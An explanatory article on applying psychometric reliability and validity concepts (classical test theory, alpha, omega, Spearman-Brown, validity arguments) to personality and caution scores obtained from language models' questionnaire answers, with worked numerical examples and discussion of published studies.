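# Reliability and validity of trait scores from language models' questionnaire answers

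## What a trait score is, and what reliability and validity mean

A trait score is a number computed from a respondent's answers to several questions and meant to measure one trait, such as agreeableness, caution or willingness to take risks. Psychologists have given people such questionnaires for about a century, and since 2022 researchers have also given them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Much of this work uses the Big Five, which describes personality with five broad traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Specialists in psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, judge trait scores by their reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusions people want to draw from the scores.

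### From answers to a score

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, illustrate the measurement of neuroticism with two statements, called items: "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A researcher shows both to a model and asks it to rate each from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). The first item is forward-keyed, which means that agreement indicates more of the trait. The second is reverse-keyed, which means that agreement indicates less of it, so the researcher subtracts its rating from 6, turning a 5 into a 1. Under the scoring rule of the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), an open collection of such items, the scale score is the sum of the ratings after this recoding.

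Suppose a model rates "I worry about things" 4 and "I keep my cool" 2. The second item is reverse-keyed, so its rating becomes 6 − 2 = 4. The sum score is 8, and the mean per item is 4.0. A second model rates both statements 4, which are recoded as 4 and 2, so its mean is 3.0, the midpoint of the scale. A third model rates both statements 3 and also has a mean of 3.0. The score doesn't distinguish the second model, which agreed with two conflicting statements, from the third, which was neutral on both. Real scales are longer, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The neuroticism scale that Meyer and colleagues used has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items.

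A probe is one presentation of one item to a language model, in one wording and option order, and it yields one answer. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues built each probe from an introduction, the item and a list of permitted answers, and then varied the text around the item. Some versions offered the numbers 1 to 5, others the letters A to E. The researchers ranked the permitted answers by the probability that the model gave to each as the next piece of text, rather than having the model write out an answer. They presented each probe separately, so one answer could not influence the next. Because a single item can have many probes, the researcher must decide how to combine the answers. The researcher must also choose the respondent, the unit that receives the score, which may be a model, a model playing a persona, or a model under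 one particular setting.

### Reliability

Classical test theory, the oldest formal account of measurement error in psychology, splits an observed score X into two parts:

X = T + E

T is the true score, the average that the respondent would obtain over an endless series of independent repetitions of the test. E is the error on this occasion. It averages zero and has no correlation with T, so the variances add: var(X) = var(T) + var(E). Reliability is the share of the total that belongs to the true scores:

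reliability = var(T) / var(X)

With people, the endless series is a thought experiment because they remember their previous answers. A researcher can come much closer to it with a language model by opening a new conversation for each repetition, but must still decide what counts as a repetition. If the wording stays fixed, any effect it has is part of T. If the wording varies at random between repetitions, that effect becomes part of E and lowers the reliability.

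Suppose the true scores of a set of models have a variance of 0.30 on the five-point scale, and the errors have a variance of 0.20. Reliability is then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60. The typical error is the square root of 0.20, about 0.45 points, so a model with an observed score of 3.4 could easily have a true score of 3.0 or 3.8. If a second set of models resemble each other more closely, with a true-score variance of only 0.05 and the same error variance, reliability drops to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20, although the questionnaire is no noisier. A reliability figure therefore applies only to the set of respondents it was calculated for.

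Nobody observes T directly, and researchers usually estimate reliability from the way a scale's items vary together, most often with the coefficients alpha and omega. Behind that practice stands a second model, which describes single items:

x = λf + e

Here x is a respondent's recoded answer to one item, written as a deviation from the item's average. The factor f is what all the items of the scale share, and e is the remainder, which is partly noise and partly specific to the item. The loading λ is how strongly the item is related to the factor. Each item has its own λ and e, but a respondent's f is the same for every item. If the e terms of different items are unrelated, the factor alone accounts for every correlation between items. When the items and the factor are in standard units, the correlation between two items equals the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.7 for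 "I worry about things" and 0.5 for "I keep my cool" (again invented) imply a correlation of 0.35.

The researcher calls f neuroticism because, having looked at the items, they believe neuroticism is what the items share. Nothing in the equation establishes this. The model describes differences between respondents, and Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that its causal interpretation does not carry over to the individual. A factor that separates fifty language models from one another need not correspond to any mechanism inside one of them. To support a claim about such a mechanism, the measurement model would have to represent the processes within a single respondent.

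### Reliable scores of the wrong thing

The name "true score" is misleading, because T contains everything about a respondent that stays the same across repetitions, whether or not it has to do with the trait. For example, a scale might have only forward-keyed items, and the models answering it might differ a little in the trait and a lot in their readiness to agree with any statement. If the trait has a variance of 0.05, the readiness to agree 0.45 and the error 0.10, and the three are uncorrelated, then reliability is 0.50 / 0.60, or 0.83. Most psychologists would consider that good, although the trait accounts for only 8 per cent of the variance.

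Response bias, the tendency to choose one option or one end of the scale regardless of the item, is an old problem in tests for people. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, cite a test of spatial ability whose scores partly reflected a habit of marking many figures as similar, and a test of reasoning from data whose scores depended heavily on a preference for "probably true" over "certainly true". They warned that "high internal consistency may lower validity", and that correlations between items support a test's validity only if the theory of the trait predicts them. Meyer and colleagues contend that response bias produces much of what researchers have reported as the psychology of language models.

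Low reliability does a different kind of damage. Error has no correlation with anything, so it dilutes every relation between the score and the rest of the world. The observed correlation between a score X and a behaviour Y is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose a caution scale has a reliability of 0.36 and its true scores correlate 0.50 with how cautiously models act. Even if the researcher measures the behaviour perfectly, the expected correlation is only 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.30. If the behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.64, the expected correlation falls to 0.24. The expected correlation with this scale cannot exceed 0.6, however closely a behaviour is tied to the trait. A researcher who finds 0.24 cannot tell from that number alone whether the trait has little to do with the behaviour or the measures are poor. Measurement error affects comparisons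 between the averages of large groups less, because independent errors largely cancel.

### Three accounts of validity

The first account grew out of the work of an American Psychological Association committee, which was trying in the early 1950s to settle what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it. If a test is meant to predict one definite outcome, a correlation with that outcome is enough. Most personality tests have no such outcome. For example, there is no agreed external measure of anxiety to check a questionnaire against. Cronbach and Meehl, who both served on the committee, proposed that a test without such an outcome measures a construct, a postulated attribute that is reflected in test performance. The construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable things.

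Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an examination. This correlation directly shows how well the test predicts sweating, but the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs much more evidence, because the test might equally measure academic ambition. They therefore add correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under electric shock, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and almost none with social class or vocational aim. The positive correlations fit a theory of anxiety, and the near-zero ones are evidence against the idea that the test measures ambition.

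This procedure requires that people agree on the network. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two researchers, one who takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not. The problem is acute for language models because much of the network around human anxiety, such as sweating palms, has no counterpart in them. Anyone who wants to talk about a model's neuroticism has to propose which connections should replace the missing ones.

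In 1995, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* combined the separate types of validity into one: an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on test scores. Validity in this sense is a property of what the scores mean rather than of the test itself. Messick distinguished six aspects of the judgement: the content of the tasks, the processes behind the answers, the fit between the scoring and the structure of the trait, generalisation across groups and settings, relations with outside measures, and consequences. Validity suffers mainly when a test is too narrow and misses part of the construct, or when it picks up "excess reliable variance" from something irrelevant to the construct. The habit of agreeing in the illustration above is an example of the second problem.

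In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued that the concept had become far too complicated. They defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Under this definition, a test can be valid before anyone has gathered evidence, and many favourable correlations don't guarantee that it is. Researchers still have to find out whether the two conditions hold, but their work shifts towards studying how the attribute produces the answers.

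The disagreement matters for language models. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a systematic review of the field, define a construct in a model as a systematic pattern in its responses and make no claim about an underlying psychological state. This is a sensible precaution against treating models as people. But the causal definition requires a trait to cause the answers, and a pattern in the answers cannot cause them. A score that only summarizes the pattern therefore describes the model without measuring anything further. A consistent tendency to agree would also count as a systematic pattern. The causal definition does not require feelings, and a disposition that training left in a model would satisfy both of its conditions if it shaped the model's questionnaire answers and its behavior elsewhere. Researchers can look for such a disposition.

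### Five kinds of evidence

Most working testers follow *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which takes a view close to Messick's. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education publish it jointly. The 2014 edition sets out five sources of validity evidence. The right-hand column below applies each source to a neuroticism score for language models, using invented examples.

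| Source of evidence | What it concerns | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the items cover the trait as the researcher defines it | Experts judge whether the items span worry, anger and low mood, and whether each makes sense for a model |
| Response processes | How the respondent arrives at an answer | The researcher reverses the order of the options and checks whether the answers still follow the statement |
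| Internal structure | Whether the answers vary together as the theory of the trait requires | A factor analysis across many models |
| Relations to other variables | Links with other tests and with behaviour | Correlations with a second neuroticism scale, and with how models react to hostile users |
| Consequences | Effects of using the scores, especially those that stem from a fault in the measurement | A firm rejects a model as unstable when its score reflects only a habit of agreeing |

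Few projects need all five kinds of evidence, and a little strong evidence on a doubtful point is more useful than a lot of weak evidence. The *Standards* do require that evidence support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. Strong evidence for one part of an argument doesn't strengthen the other parts, and on this view it is a mistake to refer to "the validity of the test" without specifying an interpretation and use. A harmful consequence counts against validity only when it can be traced to a fault in the measurement, as in the table's last row. If a score is accurate and people object to its consequences, the dispute is about policy.

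### How language models came to take personality tests

Ye and colleagues trace the idea of giving psychological tests to computers to a 1964 program that solved parts of intelligence tests. They note that by the early 2000s researchers were using the name "psychometric AI" for the effort to build machines that would excel at every established test of mental ability. Those tests mostly had right answers. Personality inventories, which don't, became practical only with models that could respond to almost any sentence.

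Several groups measured the personality of language models in 2022, using different methods. Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022), in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, prompted models with a fifty-statement Big Five questionnaire, let them reply in free text, and used a second model to classify the replies. Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a personality inventory and a values questionnaire and found personality scores similar to those of human samples. *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (2022) rewrote fifty items as sentences with a gap ("I am {blank} the life of the party"), had the early models BERT and GPT-2 complete them, and reported the results as percentiles of the human population. A "personality score" could therefore come from a classifier's labels for free-text replies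 or from the words a model chose to fill a gap.

Formal checks came later. Serapio-García and colleagues gave 18 models two Big Five inventories and eleven related tests, and found stronger evidence of reliability and validity for larger models and for those trained to follow instructions. By 2026, Meyer and colleagues had compared 56 models with almost 21,000 people on the same 300 items, and their conclusion was much less favourable. Ye and colleagues think studies that only administer a scale and report the result have limited scientific value.

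Meyer and colleagues describe three uses for the scores: judging how well a model will suit its everyday users, assessing whether it is prone to risky or harmful choices, and deciding whether models can stand in for human participants in research. Each use depends on a different claim about the scores. A company that picks a customer service chatbot for its agreeableness score needs higher-scoring models to be more patient in conversation. A safety team needs a caution score to predict how cautiously the model acts when it carries out a task. A social scientist who replaces survey respondents with simulated ones needs answers that vary and correlate as people's answers do, but the model need not have any trait of its own.

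## Stating the claim and choosing the respondents

Suppose a model scores 3.4 out of 5 on a caution questionnaire. A customer wants to know whether it is more cautious than a rival model, and its developer wants to compare its caution with that of last year's version. Evidence that answers one question may be irrelevant to the other, so the researcher has to state the claim before choosing which respondents to test and which coefficient to report. The usual method for stating the claim comes from the psychometrician Michael Kane.

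### Writing out the argument

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that testers had detailed instructions for carrying out each kind of validity study but very little advice on which kind to choose, so they could collect whatever evidence was easiest to get. Kane proposed writing down the whole line of reasoning from the scores to the conclusion, including its assumptions, and then testing the most doubtful assumptions. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, called this line of reasoning the interpretation/use argument.

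For the caution score, the argument might have four steps:

1. The model's answers to 20 items give a score of 3.4. This assumes that the researcher read the answers correctly and recoded the reverse-keyed items.
2. The model would also score about 3.4 with other wordings, other option orders and further runs. This assumes that the probes are a fair sample of the possible ones, and that there are enough of them.
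3. The model acts with moderate caution when it carries out tasks. This assumes that whatever produced the answers also affects its actions.
4. A shop can let the model issue refunds without supervision. This assumes that caution is what the job requires, that 3.4 is enough of it, and that the shop can afford the remaining mistakes.

A claim that stops at step 2 needs much less support than one that goes on to step 4. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts the method to machine learning. The last stage of its procedure, already standard in psychological testing, is to narrow the claim to what the evidence supports and then check it again. If step 2 holds but step 3 fails, for example, the researcher can still describe how the model answers questionnaires. Freiesleben and Zezulka also list three conditions that are sufficient for the kind of generalisation in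 step 2: the test material is independent of the model, it is a random sample from one fixed source, and the sample is large enough. Questionnaires can easily fail to meet the first two, because published items may appear in a model's training data and researchers usually write the alternative wordings by hand.

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects to using the word "validity" for both what a score means (steps 1 to 3) and what people do with it (step 4), because he considers these concerns incompatible. In practice, Kane's position is close to Cizek's, since Kane also holds that support for an interpretation does not justify a use, and that rejecting a use need not discredit the interpretation behind it.

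An argument can have good evidence for every step and still not support its conclusion. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that different groups often study different steps, and that a shared word can make their results look connected when they are not. One team might show that a caution scale gives stable scores for an older chatbot playing various characters. Another might show that current models with cautious intentions make fewer risky purchases. Both results concern "caution", but the first is not a premise for the second. Reynolds recommends comparing what one step establishes with what the next step assumes on five points: the object studied, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Any mismatch requires separate evidence.

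### What four common claims assume

The claim that model A is more cautious than model B is about two particular respondents, so it depends on the error in the difference between their scores. If, for example, each score has an error variance of 0.20 and the errors are independent, the difference has an error variance of 0.40 and a standard error of 0.63. A gap of half a point would then be weak evidence. The claim also assumes that the two models use the rating scale in the same way. If A tends to agree with items less than B does, regardless of content, an unbalanced questionnaire can produce a gap even when the models are equally cautious.

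A change between two versions of a model can be measured more precisely if the researcher gives both versions the same probes, because they may react to a question's wording in similar ways. Suppose each version's score has an error variance of 0.20, of which 0.15 comes from wording effects that both versions share and 0.05 from everything else. The shared part cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the difference has an error variance of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and a standard error of 0.32. The researcher must also keep the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and the sampling settings the same, or the comparison will mix changes in the model with changes in the prompt or settings.

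Predicting conduct in deployment is harder. The questionnaire and the behaviour usually occur in separate conversations, and the claim has to specify what varies, such as the model or its settings. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, correlated models' stated intentions with their subsequent behaviour, separately for each model across a range of settings. Within the same conversation, the correlation pooled over several tasks was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the relation collapsed for most models. Even the 0.75 would not help a customer choose between models, because it describes how Haiku's answers and actions vary together as its settings change. The customer needs to know whether models with higher scores behave more cautiously than models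 with lower ones.

When simulated respondents stand in for people, the claim is that, as a population, their answers have roughly the same averages, spread and correlations as those of the corresponding people. Their reliability can therefore be too high. If people's answers to a scale have a reliability of 0.70 and the simulated answers reach 0.95, the simulated respondents are too consistent. The researcher must compare the results with human data. Adding more personas will not correct a bias that they all share from the underlying model.

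### Four sets of respondents

Reliability depends on how much the respondents differ, so its meaning depends on who or what they are. Studies of language models use four kinds of respondent set.

| Respondents | Source of the variance between them | Claim it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| A panel of models | Differences between the models under a common procedure | Which models score higher |
| One model under many personas | Differences between the characters it plays | Whether simulated respondents differ consistently |
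| One model under varied settings | Effects of the system prompt, temperature and so on | How far the configuration changes the score |
| Repeated runs of one model | Chance, and anything carried over within a conversation | How large the error is for that model and prompt |

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, used a panel of 244 models and found that differences between models made up only 3 per cent of the total variance in Big Five scores. By contrast, Serapio-García and colleagues calculated reliability within each model, across 1,250 combinations of a short biography, an instruction and an answer format. Kocielnik and colleagues mainly varied the settings, combining three temperatures (which control how random a model's output is), three random seeds and three system prompts into 27 settings. This gave about 54 observations for each correlation.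 In another version, they varied the persona instead.

The same variation can be true-score variance in one design and error in another. If the respondents are one model under different system prompts, the effect of the system prompt is a real difference between respondents. If the respondents are different models, and the researcher wants conclusions that hold whatever the system prompt, that effect is error. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that no definition of a repetition of a test is universally correct. The researcher chooses what may vary between repetitions, according to how people will use the scores.

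A reliability coefficient from one set of respondents does not carry over to another, because it depends on how much the respondents differ. Suppose, for illustration, that a caution scale has an error variance of 0.20. If one model plays characters who range from reckless to timid, with a true-score variance of 0.80, the reliability is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20) = 0.80. If 20 commercial assistants that differ much less, with a true-score variance of 0.05, answer the same scale, the reliability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20. The standard error is √0.20, or 0.45 points, in both cases. If true scores and errors are normally distributed, the scale will put two randomly chosen characters in the right order about 85 per cent of the time, but two randomly chosen assistants only about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The coefficient of 0.80 from the characters therefore cannot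 be used to support a ranking of the assistants.

The standard error travels better. Lee and Harris note that it is relatively insensitive to the characteristics of the group, while reliability coefficients are sensitive to them. If a researcher knows the error variance from the persona study and the observed variance of the assistants' scores, which is 0.25 in this example, the coefficient for the assistants is

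reliability = 1 − (error variance / observed variance) = 1 − (0.20 / 0.25) = 0.20

This calculation assumes that a model answers as erratically when it plays a character as when it doesn't. That is easy to check with language models by repeating some of the probes on the assistants themselves.

Repeated runs are an odd choice of respondents. If the researcher asks every item in a new conversation, the run number is an arbitrary label, and one could shuffle the answers to each item among the runs without losing anything. The items therefore have no systematic correlation across runs, and a coefficient such as alpha will be close to zero even if the model's answers are very stable. If each run instead puts the whole questionnaire in one conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its input, and the items may correlate because later answers stay consistent with earlier ones. A high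 alpha would then be evidence of consistency within a conversation, but it would not show that the scale can distinguish one model from another.

### Repeated runs and related models

Researchers also combine these designs, for example by giving 20 models the same questionnaire 30 times each and analysing the results as 600 respondents. The reliability coefficient may be roughly right for the score from a single run, but the researcher will greatly overestimate the precision of that coefficient and of any correlation across models. A correlation of 0.30 from 600 independent respondents has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.37. With 20 respondents, the interval runs from −0.16 to 0.66, which includes zero.

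A standard formula from survey sampling shows which of these is closer to the truth. For k groups of m observations each, in which observations from the same group correlate at ρ, the effective number of independent observations for estimating an average is

effective number = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 20 models, 30 runs each and a correlation of 0.9 between runs of the same model, the effective sample size is 600 / 27.1, or about 22. More runs reduce the random error in each model's score but do not add models. One solution is to average the runs and analyse one row per model. Another is to weight the rows. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gave each of 15 runs a weight of one-fifteenth.

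Even with one row per model, the rows are not independent. A developer's large, medium and small models may share training data and methods, and many models start from another company's published weights. Zierahn and colleagues' 244 models came from 49 families. If the families were of equal size and scores within a family correlated at 0.5 (an assumption for illustration), the effective number of independent models would be about 80. Even that could be too high, because different companies train on much of the same internet text.

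Families can also affect what a scale appears to measure. Contreras repeated a factor analysis, leaving out each developer's models in turn. Most of the results hardly changed, but the factor for verbosity depended heavily on OpenAI's four models. Without them, its similarity to the original factor fell to 0.61 on an index where 0.95 counts as equivalence. Repeating the analysis takes little extra work, and anyone who reports a coefficient for a panel should do it. If the coefficient drops sharply when one developer's models are left out, the scale may mostly be separating that developer's house style from everyone else's. Such a scale could fail completely at comparing two models from the same developer.

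### Scores for a single model

A single model under one fixed configuration has no reliability coefficient, because the coefficient compares the variance between respondents with the error, and here there is only one respondent. When a paper gives a reliability "for GPT-4", it has usually treated personas, settings or runs of GPT-4 as the respondents. This is fine if the paper states it and the claim concerns those respondents.

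A researcher can report how much a model's score varies. Lee and Harris describe the conditional standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation of one respondent's scores over repeated measurements. Researchers can measure this directly in a language model by repeating the questionnaire. Suppose a researcher writes ten versions of a caution questionnaire, with the same items in different wordings and option orders, and the model scores 3.1, 3.4, 2.9, 3.6, 3.3, 3.0, 3.5, 3.2, 3.7 and 3.3. The mean is 3.30 and the standard deviation is 0.26, which is the standard error of a score from one version. The standard error of the ten-version mean is 0.26 / √10 = 0.08, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3.12 to 3.48.

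This interval accounts for variation across wordings and option orders like those in the ten versions, but not for a different set of items or another system prompt, because the researcher didn't vary those. If the researcher had run one version ten times at a temperature of zero, the scores might have been almost identical and the standard error close to zero. That would show only that the model gives the same answer to the same prompt, which is a very weak form of stability.

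It is better to measure each model's error than to borrow an average from a panel. An average error variance of 0.20 might come from a panel in which half the models have a variance of 0.05 and half have 0.35, which correspond to standard errors of 0.22 and 0.59. Models that score near either end of the scale will often seem especially precise because their answers have little room to vary.

When the score is used to make a decision, the researcher should also report how often the decision would change across wordings. If the shop in the earlier example requires a caution score of at least 3.0, the model would pass on nine of the ten versions. If it requires 3.3, the model would pass on only six, so the choice of wording would determine whether it passes.

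## Measuring internal consistency when a scale is weak

Repeating a questionnaire shows how much one model's score varies. To find out how well a scale separates a set of respondents, researchers usually measure its internal consistency, which is how strongly its items vary together. This is quicker than repeating the questionnaire. A caution scale might cover investments, medical advice and deleting files, and models that are careful about one of these may be only slightly more careful about the others. The items then correlate weakly, but their sum can still be a usable score if there are enough of them.

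### Alpha

The most common coefficient, alpha, compares the variance of the sum score with the variances of the separate items:

α = [k / (k − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the item variances / variance of the sum score)]

Here k is the number of items. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances, and alpha is zero. If they rise and fall together, the sum varies more and alpha goes up. The researcher has to recode the reverse-keyed items before computing alpha. Even then, alpha can be negative, for instance when models agree with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items alike.

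Suppose that a set of models answers ten caution items, that each item has a variance of 1 after recoding, and that every pair of items correlates 0.10. The variance of the sum score is the sum of the ten item variances plus twice the covariance of each of the 45 pairs, or 10 + 90 × 0.10 = 19. Alpha is therefore (10/9) × (1 − 10/19) = 0.53.

A second formula needs only the mean correlation between items, r̄:

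α = k r̄ / [1 + (k − 1) r̄]

In the example this is 1.0 / 1.9, again 0.53. The two formulas are equivalent only when the items have equal variances, though *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, calls them algebraically equivalent. Language models' answers can easily violate this condition, because some items draw nearly the same answer from every model. If five of the ten items had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1 and every correlation stayed at 0.10, the first formula would give 0.41 and the second would still give 0.53. The 0.41 applies to the ordinary sum score, and the 0.53 to the score a researcher would get by standardising each item before adding.

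### Omega, and what both coefficients assume

Omega starts from the single-item model x = λf + e, with factor f, loading λ and remainder e. If the factor has a variance of 1 and θ is the variance of an item's remainder, then

ω = (Σλ)² / [(Σλ)² + Σθ]

Omega is the variance that the factor contributes to the sum score, divided by the sum score's total variance as predicted by the factor model. Ten standardised items with loadings of 0.316 correlate at 0.10 with each other, and omega is 10 / (10 + 9) = 0.53, the same as alpha. Both coefficients describe the reliability of the sum score, and the reliability of weighted factor scores needs a separate calculation.

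Either coefficient equals the reliability only if a single factor accounts for all the correlations between items, each item is linearly related to that factor, and the remainders of different items are unrelated. Alpha also requires equal loadings and is too low when they differ, though often not by much. For example, if five of the ten items loaded 0.5 and five loaded 0.1, omega would be 0.51 and alpha 0.48.

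Correlations between the parts of the items that the trait does not explain do more harm, and they usually push alpha up. Two nearly identical items will correlate for reasons that have little to do with the trait, and answers given in the same conversation may too. Suppose the trait accounts for 10 per cent of each item's variance and a temporary effect of the conversation, shared by all the items, accounts for another 5 per cent. The items then correlate 0.15, and alpha for ten of them is 0.64. But the trait accounts for only 43 per cent of the variance of the sum score, and the temporary effect would differ in a new conversation. Omega has the same problem, since a one-factor model would fit these correlations perfectly and also give 0.64.

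Something like this may have happened to Kocielnik and colleagues, who calculated alpha for a 44-item Big Five inventory within each of 11 models, treating the model's settings as the respondents. For openness, alpha averaged 0.67, or 0.80 without GPT-4o Mini. Yet the openness scores correlated at only 0.01 with those from a separate session under matching settings. The items agreed with one another within each session, but the scores from one session did not predict those from the other. Giving a language model the questionnaire a second time takes little time or money, and without doing so a researcher cannot tell whether the items agree because the model has a consistent trait or only because it answered them in the same conversation.

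### Longer scales and the error in a score

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts what happens to reliability when a researcher makes a scale n times as long with items of the same quality:

new reliability = n × old reliability / [1 + (n − 1) × old reliability]

Under the Spearman-Brown formula, doubling the length of the ten-item scale raises its reliability from 0.53 to 0.69. The formula for alpha from the mean inter-item correlation, r̄, is the same formula applied to a single item with reliability r̄.

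Reliability also determines how much error to expect in one respondent's score. The standard error of measurement is

standard error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

For the ten-item scale, the standard error of measurement is √(1 − 0.53), or 0.69 standard deviations. If the errors of two models are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 0.69 × √2 = 0.97 standard deviations, so a gap of one standard deviation is about one standard error. If true scores and errors are also normally distributed, the model that scores higher by that much has more of the trait about 77 per cent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for scales of other lengths, with the mean correlation kept at 0.10 and errors given in standard deviations of each scale's scores.

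| Items | Alpha | Standard error of a score | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

The items in the 40-item scale are no better than those in the five-item scale, since any two still share only 1 per cent of their variance. Ten items with a mean correlation of 0.30 would reach almost the same alpha, 0.81. *Results on the Standard Error of the Coefficient Alpha Index of Reliability* describes length and inter-item correlation as substitutes, both for raising alpha and for estimating it precisely. Length is a poorer substitute for correlation when interpreting the score, because adding up 40 answers strengthens whatever the items weakly have in common. That might be caution or a dislike of strong statements, and the weaker the correlation between items, the harder it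 is to tell which.

The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that answers to the new items have only the trait in common with answers to the old ones. A researcher can quickly generate 30 more caution items with a language model, but if they paraphrase the first ten, the answers will have more than caution in common, and alpha will rise faster than reliability.

These standard errors cover only errors that differ from item to item, so they leave out any effect that the wording or option order has on all the items at once.

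### A high alpha can hide two traits, or a bad facet

Alpha cannot show that a scale measures one thing, because it depends on the average correlation between items and not on the pattern of correlations. A 20-item caution scale might have ten items about money and ten about what the model is willing to say. If the items correlate 0.30 within each group and zero between groups, the mean over all 190 pairs is 0.14 and alpha is 0.77. Many researchers would accept that alpha and report one caution score. A model that is cautious about money but not about what it says would then get the same score as a model with the opposite pattern.

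*The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of a scale whose overall alpha did not reveal a weak part. Its Artificial Personality Questionnaire measures how human users perceive a chatbot, but alpha is calculated in the same way as for a model's own answers. In the second of three experiments, 88 participants watched a video of about two minutes or less in which a chatbot helped a customer return a parcel, and then filled in the 90-item questionnaire. The extraversion scale had an alpha of 0.77. Of its three narrower scales, or facets, positive energy had an alpha of 0.86, sociability 0.77 and assertiveness 0.22. With a reliability of 0.22, the standard error of an assertiveness score is 0.88 standard deviations, so the score is mostly noise.

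The researchers could not extract a stable factor structure from the 88 sets of answers either. They point out that the sample was below a commonly recommended minimum of 100 for factor analysis, and it was also smaller than the number of items. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the extraversion items measure a single trait. The other two experiments, with 172 and 135 people, are more informative. Their factor analyses produced no extraversion factor, and the items on positive energy grouped with the agreeableness items. Some of the apparent consistency in extraversion probably reflected friendliness.

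Other scales in the second experiment had even higher alphas: 0.95 for conscientiousness, 0.96 for agreeableness and 0.97 for service orientation. Dregger and colleagues suggest that participants gave less noisy answers because they could skip items that did not seem to fit. The alphas may also be high because participants saw one of four versions of the chatbot, and one version was deliberately unhelpful. It averaged 1.88 out of 5 on informativeness, while the others averaged between 3.73 and 4.19. Participants who saw the unhelpful version probably rated it low on nearly everything, which would make almost any set of favourable items correlate. Calculating alpha separately within each version, or after subtracting each version's mean, would show how much of the consistency remains.

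### The 0.70 cutoff

Researchers often treat an alpha of 0.70 as the lowest acceptable value. Contreras rightly calls this threshold conventional, since it isn't derived from any calculation. *Elder-Sim* (2026), which builds simulated elderly patients from language models, labels values from 0.70 to 0.79 acceptable, 0.60 to 0.69 questionable and anything lower poor. Dregger and colleagues use looser labels, calling 0.60 "questionable" in their first experiment and "acceptable" in their third.

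A fixed cutoff for alpha doesn't account for the length of the scale. A five-item scale needs a mean correlation between items of 0.32 to reach an alpha of 0.70, while a 40-item scale needs less than 0.06. *MindShift* (2025) gave language models the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire, found alphas mostly around 0.8, and cited them in support of its conclusion that the test is a valid tool for assessing the models' personality. But many MMPI scales have about 50 items, and a scale of that length reaches 0.80 with a mean correlation of only 0.07. The study had better evidence from prompts that pushed the models strongly towards or away from a trait. In the large instruction-tuned models, scores moved in the expected direction at least 95 per cent of the time.

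The cutoff also doesn't depend on what the score is for, though some uses need a more reliable scale than others. At a reliability of 0.70, the standard error of a difference between two models is 0.77 standard deviations, so a gap of one standard deviation is still weak evidence that one model is more cautious than the other. A study of whether caution scores correlate with behaviour across 200 models can use a less reliable scale. Even at a reliability of 0.53, the observed correlation is 73 per cent of the true one, and a researcher can allow for the loss. Researchers would do better to decide how large a difference matters, work out the standard error that this requires, and derive the reliability from that.

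### Alpha from 25 respondents

An alpha calculated from a sample is itself an estimate, and panels of language models are often small. A standard confidence interval, set out by Feldt, Woodruff and Salih (1987), in *Statistical inference for coefficient alpha*, has these limits:

lower limit = 1 − (1 − α) × F(97.5)

upper limit = 1 − (1 − α) × F(2.5)

F(97.5) and F(2.5) are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the F distribution, a standard distribution for ratios of variances. Its degrees of freedom are N − 1 and (N − 1)(k − 1), where N is the number of respondents. R Documentation's *Confidence interval for Cronbach's Alpha* gives the formula but mistakenly defines c as the confidence level. The limits are correct only if c is 1 minus the confidence level, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval.

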